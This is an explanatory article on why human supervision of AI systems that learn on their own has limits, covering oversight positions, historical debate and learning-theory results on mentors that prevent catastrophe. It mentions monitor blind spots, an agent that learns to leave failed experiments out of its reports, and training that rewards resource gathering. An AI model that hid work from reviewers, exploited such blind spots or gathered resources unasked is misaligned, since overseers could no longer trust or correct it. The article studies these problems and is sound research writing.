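# Human Oversight of AI Systems That Learn on Their Own, and Its Limits

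## How AI systems learn on their own and where a supervisor can stand

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means that people monitor, review and correct AI systems. The practice is older than today's AI. Pilots watch automatic flight guidance, nurses watch infusion pumps, and factory workers watch industrial robots. The makers of those machines decide in advance what the machines will do, and the person in charge watches for departures from that. Many AI systems, by contrast, keep learning, and no person chooses each thing they learn, which makes a great difference to oversight.

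Autonomous knowledge acquisition is learning in which the system, rather than a person, determines much of what it learns from or how. A supervisor is a person or group assigned to watch such a system, with the power to refuse, correct or stop it. A common argument is that such learning is acceptable as long as a human supervises it. Whether this argument succeeds depends on five conditions (visibility, coverage, judgement, correction and reversal). How the system learns and where in the process a person can intervene determine whether a supervisor can meet them.

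### Four ways to learn without a chosen lesson

The first way is training on data that nobody has read in full. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a network with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. During training, the model predicts the next word in a text, and software then adjusts the weights to make the correct word more likely. This process repeats over trillions of words from web pages, books and computer code. People choose the broad sources and write the filters, but they cannot read all the text that gets through. Someone who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours every day gets through about 44 million words a year, so ten trillion words would take more than 200,000 years. Developers know their training data through samples and statistics, and they have even less control over what the model learns from any particular page.

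Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error, in which rewarded behaviour becomes more likely. A coding model might attempt the same repair a thousand times while a program tests each attempt and returns a score. People write the scoring rule, but the model generates the attempts it learns from, and the score gives it little instruction. *Surveying Safety-relevant AI Characteristics*, by Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, sorts supervision by how much it conveys and how often it comes. Supervision may signal only that an answer is wrong, show the right answer, or demonstrate the whole process. The paper notes that frequent supervision works better but costs more and leaves the system less autonomous. It also warns about accidental rewards. If some behaviour gives a system more computing power, and its score rises as a result, training will reinforce gathering resources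 even though nobody asked for it.

A system can also learn after its release by writing things down. Most current language models do not change their weights in use. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) write in *Position* that this is because continually updating a model's weights to learn new tasks tends to make it worse at old ones. But companies increasingly run models as agents, which take a series of actions towards a goal, often with tools such as a web browser or a programming environment. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) describes agents that work independently for minutes or hours. Even with fixed weights, an agent can save a fact to a memory file, write a skill (a reusable set of instructions) or build a tool (a small program for later use). The agent behaves differently when the next session loads those files.

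Hernández-Orallo and colleagues distinguish systems that start afresh with every input, systems whose stored knowledge changes while the learning procedure stays fixed, and systems that can rewrite any part of their own code. The last kind is rare in practice because such systems become unstable. They add that even a system with no memory of its own can draw on its past if its surroundings keep a record. A language model with a notebook fits that description. Additions like this can make a model substantially more capable. Goemans and colleagues cite Big Sleep, a Google DeepMind system that gave a language model a code browser and a debugger and became the first language-model agent to discover a previously unknown software vulnerability. Developers who test only the bare model before release may miss such abilities. Agents that alter their own model or workflow raise further problems.

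Research is the fourth way, and it gives a supervisor the least to compare the result against. For some time, AI systems were tested on whether they could repeat research that people had already done. In CORE-Bench, a benchmark that Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes, the model receives a published paper's code and data, reruns the analysis and checks whether the results match. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and were succeeding at almost all of its tasks fifteen months later. Now they produce new results. On October 6, 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released a collection of mathematical results from an internal model. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had undermined one argument and the work that depended on it, and it revised fourteen others, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).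 Mathematics is a favourable case for a supervisor, because many of the proofs came with formal versions that software can check line by line. To check a finding about a drug or a training method, somebody has to repeat the experiment.

### One cycle of a research agent

An invented example shows how these kinds of learning combine. A company asks a research agent to reduce the training time of small language models. The agent searches the web and picks nine papers, two collections of code and a forum post. A supervisor could instead have supplied a reading list or restricted the search to approved sites. The agent reads all twelve sources in minutes. The forum post suggests that removing duplicate documents from the training data, a standard step, takes time and does little good.

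The agent then plans an experiment in which it will train small models with and without the step on a sample of the company's data. Each run takes five minutes, so it can complete about a hundred by morning. The agent may need permission to use the machines before it starts, which a supervisor can grant or refuse. Somebody could also stop the runs during the night, for example if the agent started using machines that another team needed.

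In the morning the agent reports that skipping duplicate removal saves 8% of the time and does not reduce accuracy. The supervisor should grade the result at this point. A careful supervisor would ask how many duplicates the sample contained and learn that there were almost none, so the experiment could not have revealed any harm. If the supervisor approves the result without asking, the agent adds a line to its memory file saying that removing duplicates is unnecessary. If the company also uses that approval as a reward in further training, the mistake will influence the model's weights too.

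Three weeks later another team gives the agent a much larger job, using a collection of web pages full of duplicates. The agent loads its memory, finds the line and skips the step. The person who approves this second job sees an ordinary-looking plan that doesn't mention the forum post or the unsuitable sample. A supervisor could have deleted the line at any time in those three weeks, but only if someone had opened the file and recognised it as wrong. Deleting it after the second job would still prevent a third mistake, but it would not fix the model that the company has already trained on bad data.

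### In the loop, on the loop and after it

A human is "in the loop" if they must approve each step before the system takes it, and "on the loop" if they watch the system proceed by itself and may step in. In this story, the request for machine time had a human in the loop, while the night's runs had at most a human on the loop. The two arrangements differ most when the supervisor is absent or distracted, because only an agent that needs approval will stop and wait.

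People move between these positions, sometimes by changing a single setting. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice*, Anthropic's study of how people use its coding agent, Claude Code, found that users had all the agent's actions approved automatically in roughly 20% of sessions, and that this share grows as they gain experience. A user who switches to automatic approval is no longer in the loop, and is on the loop only if they keep watching the screen.

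Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, make a different distinction, between control and oversight. They reviewed writing on management and on AI and found that it uses the two words inconsistently. They define control as operational measures taken before or during a system's operation to prevent failures. Oversight takes place after the fact or at the level of policy and governance, and it detects failures, repairs them or gives people reasons to avoid future ones. They call the two together supervision. Preventive oversight always requires some control. For example, an alarm that alerts a person to unusual behaviour is a form of oversight, but it prevents harm only if the person can act on it, such as by shutting the system down.

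This meaning is narrower than the usual one. Most people who call for human oversight of AI want monitoring, review and correction at every stage, including while the system runs, and the argument that supervision makes learning acceptable relies on that broader meaning. The narrower distinction is still useful for asking what a particular supervisor, such as the research agent's, can achieve and when.

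| Point in the cycle | What the supervisor can do | Timing | In Manheim and Homewood's terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking sources | Choose or restrict the material | Before the fact | Control |
| Starting the experiment | Approve or refuse the step | Before the fact, in the loop | Control |
| Running the experiment | Watch, and stop the run | During, on the loop | Active oversight that triggers control |
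| Reporting the result | Grade it | After the fact | Oversight, or control if the grade feeds training |
| Storing the conclusion | Correct or delete the record | After this task, before the next | Oversight of this task, control over the next |

The last two rows are hard to classify because the system learns. Manheim and Homewood acknowledge that the classification depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. For example, an automated production line with a human inspector at the end can be described as a machine plus outside oversight or as a single system with a human in the loop. They class training on human ratings as control because it takes place before release, but an agent that keeps notes continues to learn after release. Reviewing Monday's conclusion is after-the-fact oversight of Monday's work, and it is also the last chance to control what the agent does with that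 conclusion on Tuesday. Late review is therefore more useful for a learning system than for a fixed one, but only if the reviewer checks the record before the agent uses it again.

Each position has weaknesses. Control in advance requires a well-understood system and clearly defined limits, and Manheim and Homewood consider such controls impossible to design where the context keeps changing or the scope of action is open. A reading list suits an agent with one narrow question, but not one whose task is to find what others have missed. A human in the loop can have little real influence if the job is to approve a decision that the software has in effect already made. A human on the loop often struggles to keep up with the system, but can also struggle to understand it. Manheim and Homewood give the example of language models that change code in complex systems. Automated tests can check such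 changes, but watching them in real time achieves little, because even the software's developers often do not know what a change will affect.

After-the-fact review works only if the supervisor can find the failure and repair it. A bank that catches a fraudulent transfer in time can reverse it. Other errors are hard to find because they affect the data that would reveal them. Manheim and Homewood give the example of predictive policing, where software sends officers to a district, the officers record more crime there because they are present to see it, and the new records appear to confirm the forecast. The research agent's note could have a similar effect, because once the agent stops removing duplicates, it no longer produces the comparison that would show the note is wrong.

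Manheim and Homewood suggest multiplying three rates as a rough measure of a supervisory arrangement: coverage, detection and remediation. Suppose a reviewer checks half of an agent's stored conclusions, spots 80% of the errors in those, and repairs 90% of the errors found. Then 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.36, so almost two thirds of the errors remain. The formula leaves out how serious each error is and how long it stood before anyone found it, but it does show that a reviewer's skill and care cannot make up for conclusions that nobody checks.

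### How much agents do unattended

These positions matter more when agents can do a lot without help. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 18, 2026) measures how the company's own researchers use agents. In October, agents completed 46% of delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours without anyone stepping in, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Agents ran for an average of about 46 hours per researcher per day, equal to 5.7 eight-hour workdays. For more than two thirds of the researchers, the daily peak averaged at least four agents running at once.

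The Rundown AI cautioned that the mix of tasks changed over the period, so the trend may partly reflect researchers getting better at choosing what to hand over, and that running time measures activity rather than quality. Success also varies widely with the kind of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported that agents succeeded unaided at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at only about a quarter of those involving complex inference code, the software that runs a finished model.

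Anthropic instead estimates how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads", meaning that Claude completes most of a task from a broad instruction under human supervision. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026) reported the company's estimate as 26%, and The Rundown AI put the figure for February at under 1%. The estimate rests partly on ratings that Claude itself generated. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposes to publish this number regularly, together with a measure of how well people oversee what its agents do.

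## The argument that a supervisor makes broad learning acceptable

Anthropic's definition of work that Claude "leads" includes a human who supervises the work, corrects its course and approves the results. Many people find a system that learns on its own acceptable if a human oversees it in this way. People discussed the idea before any machine could test it. In 1950, Alan Turing described a machine that would learn from a teacher, and ten years later two other computing pioneers disagreed in *Science* about whether people could keep control of such a machine.

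### Turing, Wiener and Samuel

Turing (1950) suggested writing a program like a child's mind and educating it, because writing an adult mind by hand would take too long. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, and thought sixty people working at that rate might finish the job in fifty years. The teacher would use rewards and punishments, which is the basic idea of reinforcement learning. Turing also expected the machine to receive some of its rules from authority and to produce others itself, for example by scientific induction.

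Turing wrote that the teacher of such a machine would "often be very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", though still able to predict its behaviour to some extent. He presented this as a difference from ordinary computing, not as a danger. In ordinary computing, the programmer tries to keep a clear picture of the machine's state at every moment. But Turing knew that predicting a machine from its behaviour has limits. He had written a small program for the Manchester computer that answered one sixteen-figure number with another, and he defied anyone to learn enough from its answers to predict its reply to a new number.

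Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), thought this kind of ignorance was dangerous. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he conceded that people might eventually understand any machine they built. But he worried that a fast machine may finish its task long before anyone works out how it did so, when it is too late for criticism to prevent anything. His example of a learning machine was a checkers program that could beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play and training.

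People often told Wiener that learning machines posed no new danger because their owners could turn them off. In *Cybernetics*, he answered that to use the switch well, a person must know when the danger point has come, and that building the machine does not guarantee this knowledge. In the *Science* article, he compared the problem with ataxia, a disorder in which patients cannot stand, even though their muscles may be sound, because they cannot sense their body's position. A supervisor can likewise have full power to intervene but lack the information that would justify using it. Wiener also described a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner might go bankrupt because he learned only after six months of unsaleable bottles that he should have stopped production.

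Arthur Samuel of IBM, the programmer who lost to the checkers machine, replied in *Science* that September. He wrote that a machine "does not possess a will" and that, apart from rare malfunctions, only what someone has put into it comes out (reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). He argued that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or follow from the programmer's intentions by rules the programmer specified.

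Wiener's article had argued against this assumption, and Samuel's reply does not really answer the objection. Samuel was right about responsibility, since a person had written the rules by which the program adjusted its play. But he could not tell from those rules which strategies the program would arrive at, and he lost to them. Samuel (1981) still described Wiener's later views as an "almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation" and judged the fears largely unjustified, given how much good computers had done. However, most computers in the two decades after Wiener's article ran fixed programs, so their record is weak evidence about machines that learn.

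### Why people want systems that keep learning

People who defend learning under a supervisor today usually start from its benefits. David Silver, who led the work on the Go-playing program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, expect the largest benefits to come from learning that depends less on people. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they predict agents that will gain superhuman abilities by learning mainly from their own experience instead of from human data. According to Crouse, in *Is 'The Era of Experience' Upon Us?*, such agents would pursue ambitious goals over long periods, motivated by their experience of their surroundings rather than by human judgement.

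Crouse reports that Silver and Sutton also acknowledge the risks, including fewer chances for people to intervene and systems that are harder to interpret. Both risks make a supervisor's job harder. A person who rates each answer can reject a bad one before the system learns from it. If the reward comes directly from a laboratory instrument or a sales figure, nobody does that check unless the designers add it.

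Refusing these benefits may not be the cautious choice. *Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026) argues that a frozen system becomes less safe after its release because the world around it changes in four ways. The system's own actions change it, as when a recommendation system alters its users' tastes. Outside conditions shift with the seasons, the market or the wear on a robot's joints. The people in charge revise the goals or the safety rules. And situations arise that training never included, including rare disasters that the system may treat as impossible. When the joint of a simulated pendulum gradually rusted, a fixed controller failed, while one that kept learning maintained its performance.

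They also describe two commercial systems. Cursor Tab, which suggests code to programmers as they work, handles more than 400 million requests a day, and its makers release a version, collect data from it and begin the next update within one and a half to two hours. The method cut the number of suggestions by 21% and raised the rate at which users accepted them by 28%. In 2021, the ride-hailing company Lyft began using a system that learns from the results of its own matches between drivers and riders. Lyft credits the system with over $30 million a year in additional revenue.

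These figures show that continual learning can be worthwhile, but they do not measure safety. When Behdin and colleagues write that fixed systems "are not a viably safer alternative", they rely on the general point that such systems either degrade or need human intervention. That is a good reason to keep watching a fixed system, but it does not show that a learning system needs less watching, because a system can learn bad lessons from a changing world as well as good ones. Behdin and colleagues note that a failing sensor can corrupt what a system learns, and they limit their claim to systems that still receive a trustworthy measure of success after release. They also exempt problems that a system has solved completely, such as checkers, which a program now plays perfectly, with nothing left to learn.

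A middle course is for people to freeze a system, watch it and retrain it when they think it necessary. Behdin and colleagues regard leaving the decision to people as a drawback, because it limits updates to what people already know. But it also gives a supervisor the chance to refuse an update. At Cursor's pace, at least 25 million requests arrive between versions, so a supervisor can look at statistics and samples but not at most of what the system has learned from. Behdin and colleagues recommend constant monitoring and a fallback system that can take over if the learner behaves unexpectedly.

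### What the supervisor has to achieve

According to this argument, learning brings benefits that people would not want to give up, and freezing a system does not make it safe. A learning system will sometimes pick up harmful lessons, but a supervisor can catch them before they do lasting damage, so learning under a supervisor is acceptable.

The argument's weak point is its claim about the supervisor, which holds only if that person or group meets five conditions. The table applies them to the research agent that wrongly concluded it could stop removing duplicate documents from training data. In each row, the supervisor fails one condition and meets the other four.

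| Condition | What the supervisor must do | How the agent's mistake survives if only this fails |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility | See what the system has learned | The agent skips the step and records the change nowhere |
| Coverage | Check enough of what it has learned | The note sits in a file that nobody opens |
| Judgement | Tell good lessons from bad ones | A reviewer reads the note and agrees with it |
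| Correction | Make sure the system learns the right lesson | A reviewer rejects the result, and the agent learns to leave such experiments out of its reports |
| Reversal | Stop the system and undo the harm in time | A reviewer finds the mistake after the company has trained a model on the bad data |

Visibility takes more than a complete record of what the system did. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Ineliminable Anchor*, prove that a monitor that reads only a system's own inputs, outputs, internal states and logs cannot distinguish two runs with identical records, even if the system has drifted from its goal in one of them. The monitor must give both runs the same verdict, so it is wrong about one. Extra monitors that read the same record do not help. A made-up entry in a bibliography, for example, can look just like a real one, and only a search of the literature will expose it.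 The research agent's supervisor faced a similar problem, because a report that accuracy had not fallen would read the same whether the sample was full of duplicates or had almost none.

Coverage depends on how often someone checks as well as how much they look at. Li and colleagues treat a long task as a chain of steps. If each step is right with probability at least p, given that all the earlier ones were right, then N steps in a row are all right with probability at least p^N. To keep that figure at or above a target t, the supervisor can leave at most this many steps between checks:

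N = ln t / ln p, rounded down

If each step is 95% reliable and the target is 50%, N is 13. At 99% reliability, N rises to 68. Better systems therefore need fewer checks for the same amount of work, although companies may respond by giving them much more work.

In the same model, the risk of error depends heavily on the reviewer's judgement. A task of 100 steps with a check at least every 13 steps needs eight checks. If the reviewer repairs 99% of the faulty stretches and never spoils a sound one, the chance that an error gets past any check is at most 3.8%. If the reviewer repairs only 80%, that limit rises to about 56%. Real reviewers also spoil sound work. Li and colleagues cite an analysis of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did better than people alone, but on average worse than the better of the two working alone.

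Correction can fail even when the supervisor's verdict is right. Turing pointed out that if a teacher can communicate only through rewards and punishments, the amount of information the pupil receives cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments given. A thousand yes-or-no verdicts carry at most a thousand bits, about as much as 125 characters of plain text, and several different lessons may fit them equally well. Turing therefore wanted the teacher to be able to give orders in a language as well. People who supervise today's agents can explain in words what was wrong. But if a company uses only their approvals as the training reward, their explanations never reach the model's weights.

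Wiener's warning about speed applies most directly to the condition of reversal. To reverse a mistake, the supervisor needs a working switch, a way to repair the damage, and enough warning to use them. The ability to reverse mistakes can also make up for weakness in the other conditions, since an error of judgement does little harm if the supervisor can easily undo it. The supervisor has to catch irreversible mistakes before they happen.

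### Lower risk without a guarantee

Oversight that falls short of these conditions can still be worth having. If a reviewer removes half of the bad notes in an agent's memory, and those notes are no less harmful than the ones left behind, the reviewer prevents about half of the harm. That may be enough where mistakes are small and repairable. Lyft tested its learning system by switching back and forth between policies (the rules a system uses to choose its actions) and comparing the results before using the new one everywhere. Lyft handles hundreds of millions of matches a year, and nobody had to understand each one to see whether the service had improved.

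Rare, irreparable mistakes are different. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 changes a year to an important system, and each has a one in 10,000 chance of causing irreparable damage. The chance of at least one such mistake in a year is about 9.5%. A supervisor who independently stops nine out of ten of the dangerous changes reduces that to about 1%, but the chance over twenty years is still about 18%.

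The improvement also disappears if the company lets the agent make ten times as many changes because a supervisor is watching, since the annual chance of disaster then returns to about 9.5%. This is a particular problem when supervision is the reason for allowing more learning. Imperfect oversight makes a given amount of learning safer, but it doesn't determine how much learning to allow.

### Making oversight a condition, or relying on it less

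Some scientists have nevertheless made human involvement a condition for self-improving AI. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between scientists from China and Western countries, issued a statement in 2024 that would bar AI systems from copying or improving themselves "without explicit human approval and assistance". Taken literally, this requires a person to help with the improvement as well as approve it.

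Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, argue that approval means nothing if the person does not understand what they are approving. They propose that independent auditors select a piece of AI research and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. If those people cannot explain it well enough, development of that work stops until they can. Such an audit would test whether supervisors understand the work well enough to judge it. It would do less to reveal what a model has learned. Bodkin and colleagues do not expect anyone to explain the root causes of a model's behaviour beyond what the industry understands, so a team could pass without knowing part of what its model had learned.

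Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025), in *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, distinguish systems that pursue set objectives, systems that also adapt to changes around them, and systems that develop their own objectives. They call a system of the third kind fully autonomous if it lacks "responsible human oversight", and they oppose fully autonomous systems indefinitely. On this view, oversight determines whether a system that develops its own objectives is acceptable, so the meaning of "responsible" matters. Unless someone specifies what the supervisor must achieve, a company could satisfy the rule by appointing a person who rarely checks the system.

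Adewumi and colleagues draw on a 2025 analysis by Margaret Mitchell and co-authors, who found that risks to people increase with the autonomy of AI systems. In a 2026 passage that Bodkin and colleagues quote, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi went further and argued that current ways of developing and deploying agents help degrade human oversight. If they are right, the spread of agents makes it harder to provide the supervision that is supposed to make agents acceptable.

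Li and colleagues defend a narrower role for people. They think software can take over routine checks once someone has shown that it works, and that people can check less often as systems become more reliable. But they hold that people or institutions must keep the authority to set and change a system's goals. This role takes much less of the supervisor's time, though someone still has to notice when a system no longer serves the goal it was given.

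In 2025, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, and colleagues proposed instead to build a "Scientist AI" with no goals to pursue in the world, so that safety would depend less on a watcher. One part would form theories to explain data, and another would use those theories to answer questions. Both would account for uncertainty, to avoid confident answers that the evidence does not support. Bengio and colleagues also suggested using such a system as a guardrail that estimates whether an agent's proposed action would cause harm and blocks the action if the risk is too high.

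Such a system would help most with reversal, because an answer has little effect on the world until somebody acts on it. It would help less with judgement, because a Scientist AI could learn from an unrepresentative sample just as the research agent did, and people would still have to decide whether to believe predictions they could not easily check. Its developers would also have to control how others used it. Someone could create an agent by connecting it to software that carries out whatever plan it rates most likely to succeed.

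## What learning theory proves about a learner that can ask for help

If a learner recognised risky steps and asked for help, its supervisor might catch irreversible mistakes in time without watching every step. Researchers in learning theory, the mathematical study of what algorithms can learn and how quickly, have worked out some of the conditions under which this works. They call any irreparable harm a "catastrophe", however small, so a fatal mistake in a single operation counts. They call a supervisor the learner can ask a "mentor".

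### When one mistake is final

Suppose every step a learner takes has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance of getting through N steps safely is (1 − 0.000001)^N, which is about 37% after a million steps and about 0.005% after ten million. To keep the total risk over a million steps at 1%, the risk per step would have to be about one in 100 million.

A learner can become safer with practice at every step and still be certain to cause a catastrophe eventually, if its risk falls too slowly. If the risk of catastrophe at step k is 1/k, counting from k = 2, the chance of avoiding one through step n is exactly 1/n, which shrinks towards zero. If the risk is 1/k², that chance never falls below one half.

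Most learning theory doesn't address errors that can't be undone. It usually measures regret, which is how much worse a learner does than a reference policy, and the usual goal is for the average regret per step to fall to zero. A learner can make many serious errors and still meet that goal if it then does well for long enough to bring the average down. The proofs typically assume that the environment resets after each attempt, or that the learner can always get back to where it was. A surgical robot can't start again on the same patient the way a chess program can start a new game.

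Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, uses two tiny worlds to show why some such assumption is necessary. In one world, action A earns a point every time, while action B leads to a trap, a state that earns nothing forever. In the other, B earns the point and A leads to the trap. A learner that does not know which world it is in can find out only by acting, and its first action may lead to the trap. Every algorithm therefore does badly in at least one world unless the learner gets information from somewhere other than its own trials. Kosoy adds that algorithms which explore by sometimes acting at random eventually enter every trap they encounter.

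### The agent that has to try everything

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove a more general result about asymptotically optimal agents. An agent is asymptotically optimal if, in every environment a computer could simulate, its expected future reward approaches the best it could achieve from its current position. Even an agent stuck in a trap meets this standard, because it could do no better from there.

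The theorem assumes that no course of action in the agent's actual environment leads to near-maximal reward forever (the "No Heaven" assumption), though the agent may still receive the maximum reward infinitely often. Under this assumption, an asymptotically optimal agent will, with probability 1, eventually be destroyed or incapacitated.

The proof relies on the fact that the agent can never rule out a large reward from an action it has stopped trying. Suppose it has opened a certain valve 100 times, with poor results, and stops. Some computable environment matches everything the agent has seen, but gives maximal reward forever after the 101st opening. An agent that never opens the valve again would fall short of the best possible result in that environment, so it would not be asymptotically optimal. The same reasoning applies to every computable course of action in every kind of situation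 that keeps recurring, so the agent has to try each one infinitely often. If one of them destroys the agent with probability at least ε each time, the chance of surviving n attempts is at most (1 − ε)^n, which goes to zero as n grows.

An asymptotically optimal agent can avoid destroying itself only if it loses every opportunity to do so. Cohen and colleagues call such an agent incapacitated, because an autopilot with no way to crash its aircraft, for example, has lost much of its control over it. One of them wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tested the idea, which an asymptotically optimal agent would eventually have done.

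The theorem gives designers a reason not to aim for an agent that explores by itself until it has missed nothing. It does not predict that any particular system will destroy itself, because it does not establish when the agent will be destroyed, and no AI system in use today is guaranteed to be optimal in every computable environment. An agent can survive by leaving some things untried, but it then needs a way to decide which things to avoid.

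### Handing exploration to a mentor

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee that leaves exploration to a mentor. Mentee assigns a probability to each hypothesis about its environment and to each hypothesis about how the mentor behaves. At every step, it calculates its expected information gain, which is how much it expects those probabilities to change if the mentor takes over for one step, two steps and so on. The larger the expected gain, the more likely Mentee is to hand over control. When it keeps control, it takes the action with the highest expected reward given its current probabilities.

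Cohen and colleagues prove that the probability of Mentee handing over to the mentor falls to zero, because Mentee starts with finite uncertainty and so has only a finite amount to learn. They also prove that, in the long run, Mentee performs at least as well as the mentor. It can do better because it learns from what the mentor does without having to copy it.

The experiment placed Mentee on a grid of 100 cells. Each cell had a 20% chance of containing a trap, and an agent that entered a trap lost 30 points at every step from then on. Some cells held dispensers that gave a point three times out of four. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee scored higher than its mentor and higher than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee let the mentor act for about 6.7% of its steps. The experiment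 shows that a mentor who is bad at the task can still be very useful, but this mentor knew where every trap was.

Cohen and colleagues point out that the guarantee makes only Mentee's exploration safe. When Mentee acts on its own, it may generalise badly from what it has observed and run into a disaster it did not predict.

Cohen and colleagues have the mentor choose actions instead of vetoing the agent's. People avoid many dangerous sequences of actions only because those sequences are too complicated or strange to occur to them, and they might not recognise the danger if a machine proposed one. Having the mentor choose the action keeps this protection, which is lost when a supervisor only approves or refuses the agent's plans. If a mentor can recognise dangerous actions as they come up, Cohen and colleagues think it better simply to block them, as people have done for programs learning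 Atari games.

### Asking in unfamiliar situations

Mentee has to weigh every computable environment, which no real computer can do exactly. The learner in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) instead needs the simpler ability to measure how similar its present situation is to earlier ones.

At each step t, their learner observes a situation x_t and either chooses an action y_t or asks the mentor and takes the mentor's action. The payoff μ_t(x_t, y_t) is the chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened already. The chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether is the product of the payoffs:

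μ_1(x_1, y_1) × μ_2(x_2, y_2) × … × μ_T(x_T, y_T)

Regret is the mentor's product minus the learner's. If the mentor would have had a 99% chance of avoiding disaster and the learner has a 95% chance, the regret is 0.04. Plaut, Zhu and Russell want total regret, not just average regret per step, to approach zero as the number of steps T grows. They assume the learner never observes the payoffs and learns only from the mentor's answers, because in reality people see whether a disaster happened but not how likely it was.

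To use an answer more than once, the learner needs an assumption that Plaut, Zhu and Russell call local generalization. Writing m(x) for the mentor's action in situation x, they assume that for any two situations x and x′:

|μ_t(x, m(x)) − μ_t(x, m(x′))| ≤ L × ‖x − x′‖

The left side is the difference in safety between the mentor's action for this situation and the action the mentor would take in the other one. The right side is a constant L times the distance between the two situations. If L is 0.01 and the situations are 0.1 apart, using the mentor's action from the other situation lowers the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most 0.001.

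They prove that this assumption is not enough. In the worst case, any algorithm that asks for help on a vanishing share of steps has regret approaching 1 as T grows. This means the learner is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor could have avoided with certainty.

The proof divides the possible situations into many small sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly risky, and the safe action in one section gives no clue about the next. With 10,000 sections, a million steps and 1,000 questions to the mentor, at least 9,000 sections contain no question. The learner has to guess in those sections, and it guesses wrongly on about 450,000 steps. With L = 1, a wrong action carries a risk of only one in 40,000 on average, yet the learner's chance of getting through all the steps safely is about one in 77,000. Because the risk at each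 step is so small, a supervisor who sampled a few hundred steps would probably see nothing go wrong.

For their positive result, Plaut, Zhu and Russell assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is learnable in the standard sense. One version of this assumption requires the class to have a finite VC dimension and the situations not to cluster too tightly around a few points. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of situations for which every possible assignment of two actions matches some policy in the class. Policies of the form "operate if the tumour is larger than c" have a VC dimension of 1. The other version lets an adversary choose the situations but requires a finite Littlestone dimension, a stricter measure of how hard the class is to learn.

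For a choice between two actions, their algorithm works as follows:

1. Build a finite list of candidate policies that approximates the class, and give them all equal weight.
2. At each step, ask the mentor with a small fixed probability. After such a question, reduce the weight of every policy that disagrees with the answer.
3. Choose a policy, normally at random in proportion to the weights, and see which action it proposes.
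4. Find the most similar stored situation in which the mentor chose that same action. If even that one is too far away, ask the mentor, take the mentor's action and store the case.
5. Otherwise, take the proposed action.

The random questions limit how often the learner departs from what the mentor would have done. The similarity check limits the harm of each departure, since the learner acts alone only when the mentor has approved the same action in a similar case. Together, they make total regret and the share of steps on which the learner asks a question go to zero as T grows, so the learner gradually needs less supervision without becoming much more dangerous than its mentor.

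### Earning rewards where actions have lasting effects

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to agents that must earn rewards as well as avoid catastrophe, in environments where each action changes what comes next and the environment is never reset. The paper measures regret by comparing two separate runs from the same start, one by the mentor and one by the agent. An agent that falls into a trap on its first move therefore accumulates regret on every later step, even if it then does the best it can.

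They divide this regret into two parts, which measure how much worse the agent's situations are than those the mentor would have reached, and how much worse the agent's actions are than the mentor's would be in the agent's situations. They show that an algorithm with a general guarantee against catastrophe keeps both parts small, so the agent's average reward per step approaches the mentor's while the share of steps on which it asks for help falls to zero. They believe this may be the first formal proof that an agent can achieve this in an unknown environment with unlimited possible situations, irreparable errors and no resets.

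The guarantee takes many more steps to become useful when a situation takes many numbers to describe. If it takes n numbers, the bound on questions over T steps grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), so the bound on the share of steps with a question shrinks as T^(−1/(2n+2)). The table shows what this implies if all the constants in the bound equal 1.

| Numbers describing a situation | Share of steps with a question, over a million steps | Steps needed to bring the share down to 10% |
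|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10 thousand |
| 10 | 53% | 10^22 |
| 100 | 93% | 10^202 |

Language models represent text with thousands of numbers, although the situations they encounter may vary in far fewer ways that matter. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues say the algorithm is not ready for practical use. They suggest that starting with existing data, instead of none, could considerably reduce the number of questions.

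Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning needs far fewer questions, but only in much simpler worlds. In each round, the agent either acts or delegates the choice to an advisor and watches what the advisor does. The advisor must be "sane", meaning that it never takes an action that leads into a trap and has at least a small probability of taking the best action. If every action is safe, even an advisor that acts at random is sane.

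The agent begins with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing both the environment and the advisor, and drops those that become too improbable. It picks one of the remaining hypotheses at random and follows the best policy under it for a stretch of time. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take that action under every remaining hypothesis. A sane advisor never enters a trap, so an action that passes this check is safe as long as the true hypothesis is still on the list. If the action fails, the agent delegates to the advisor.

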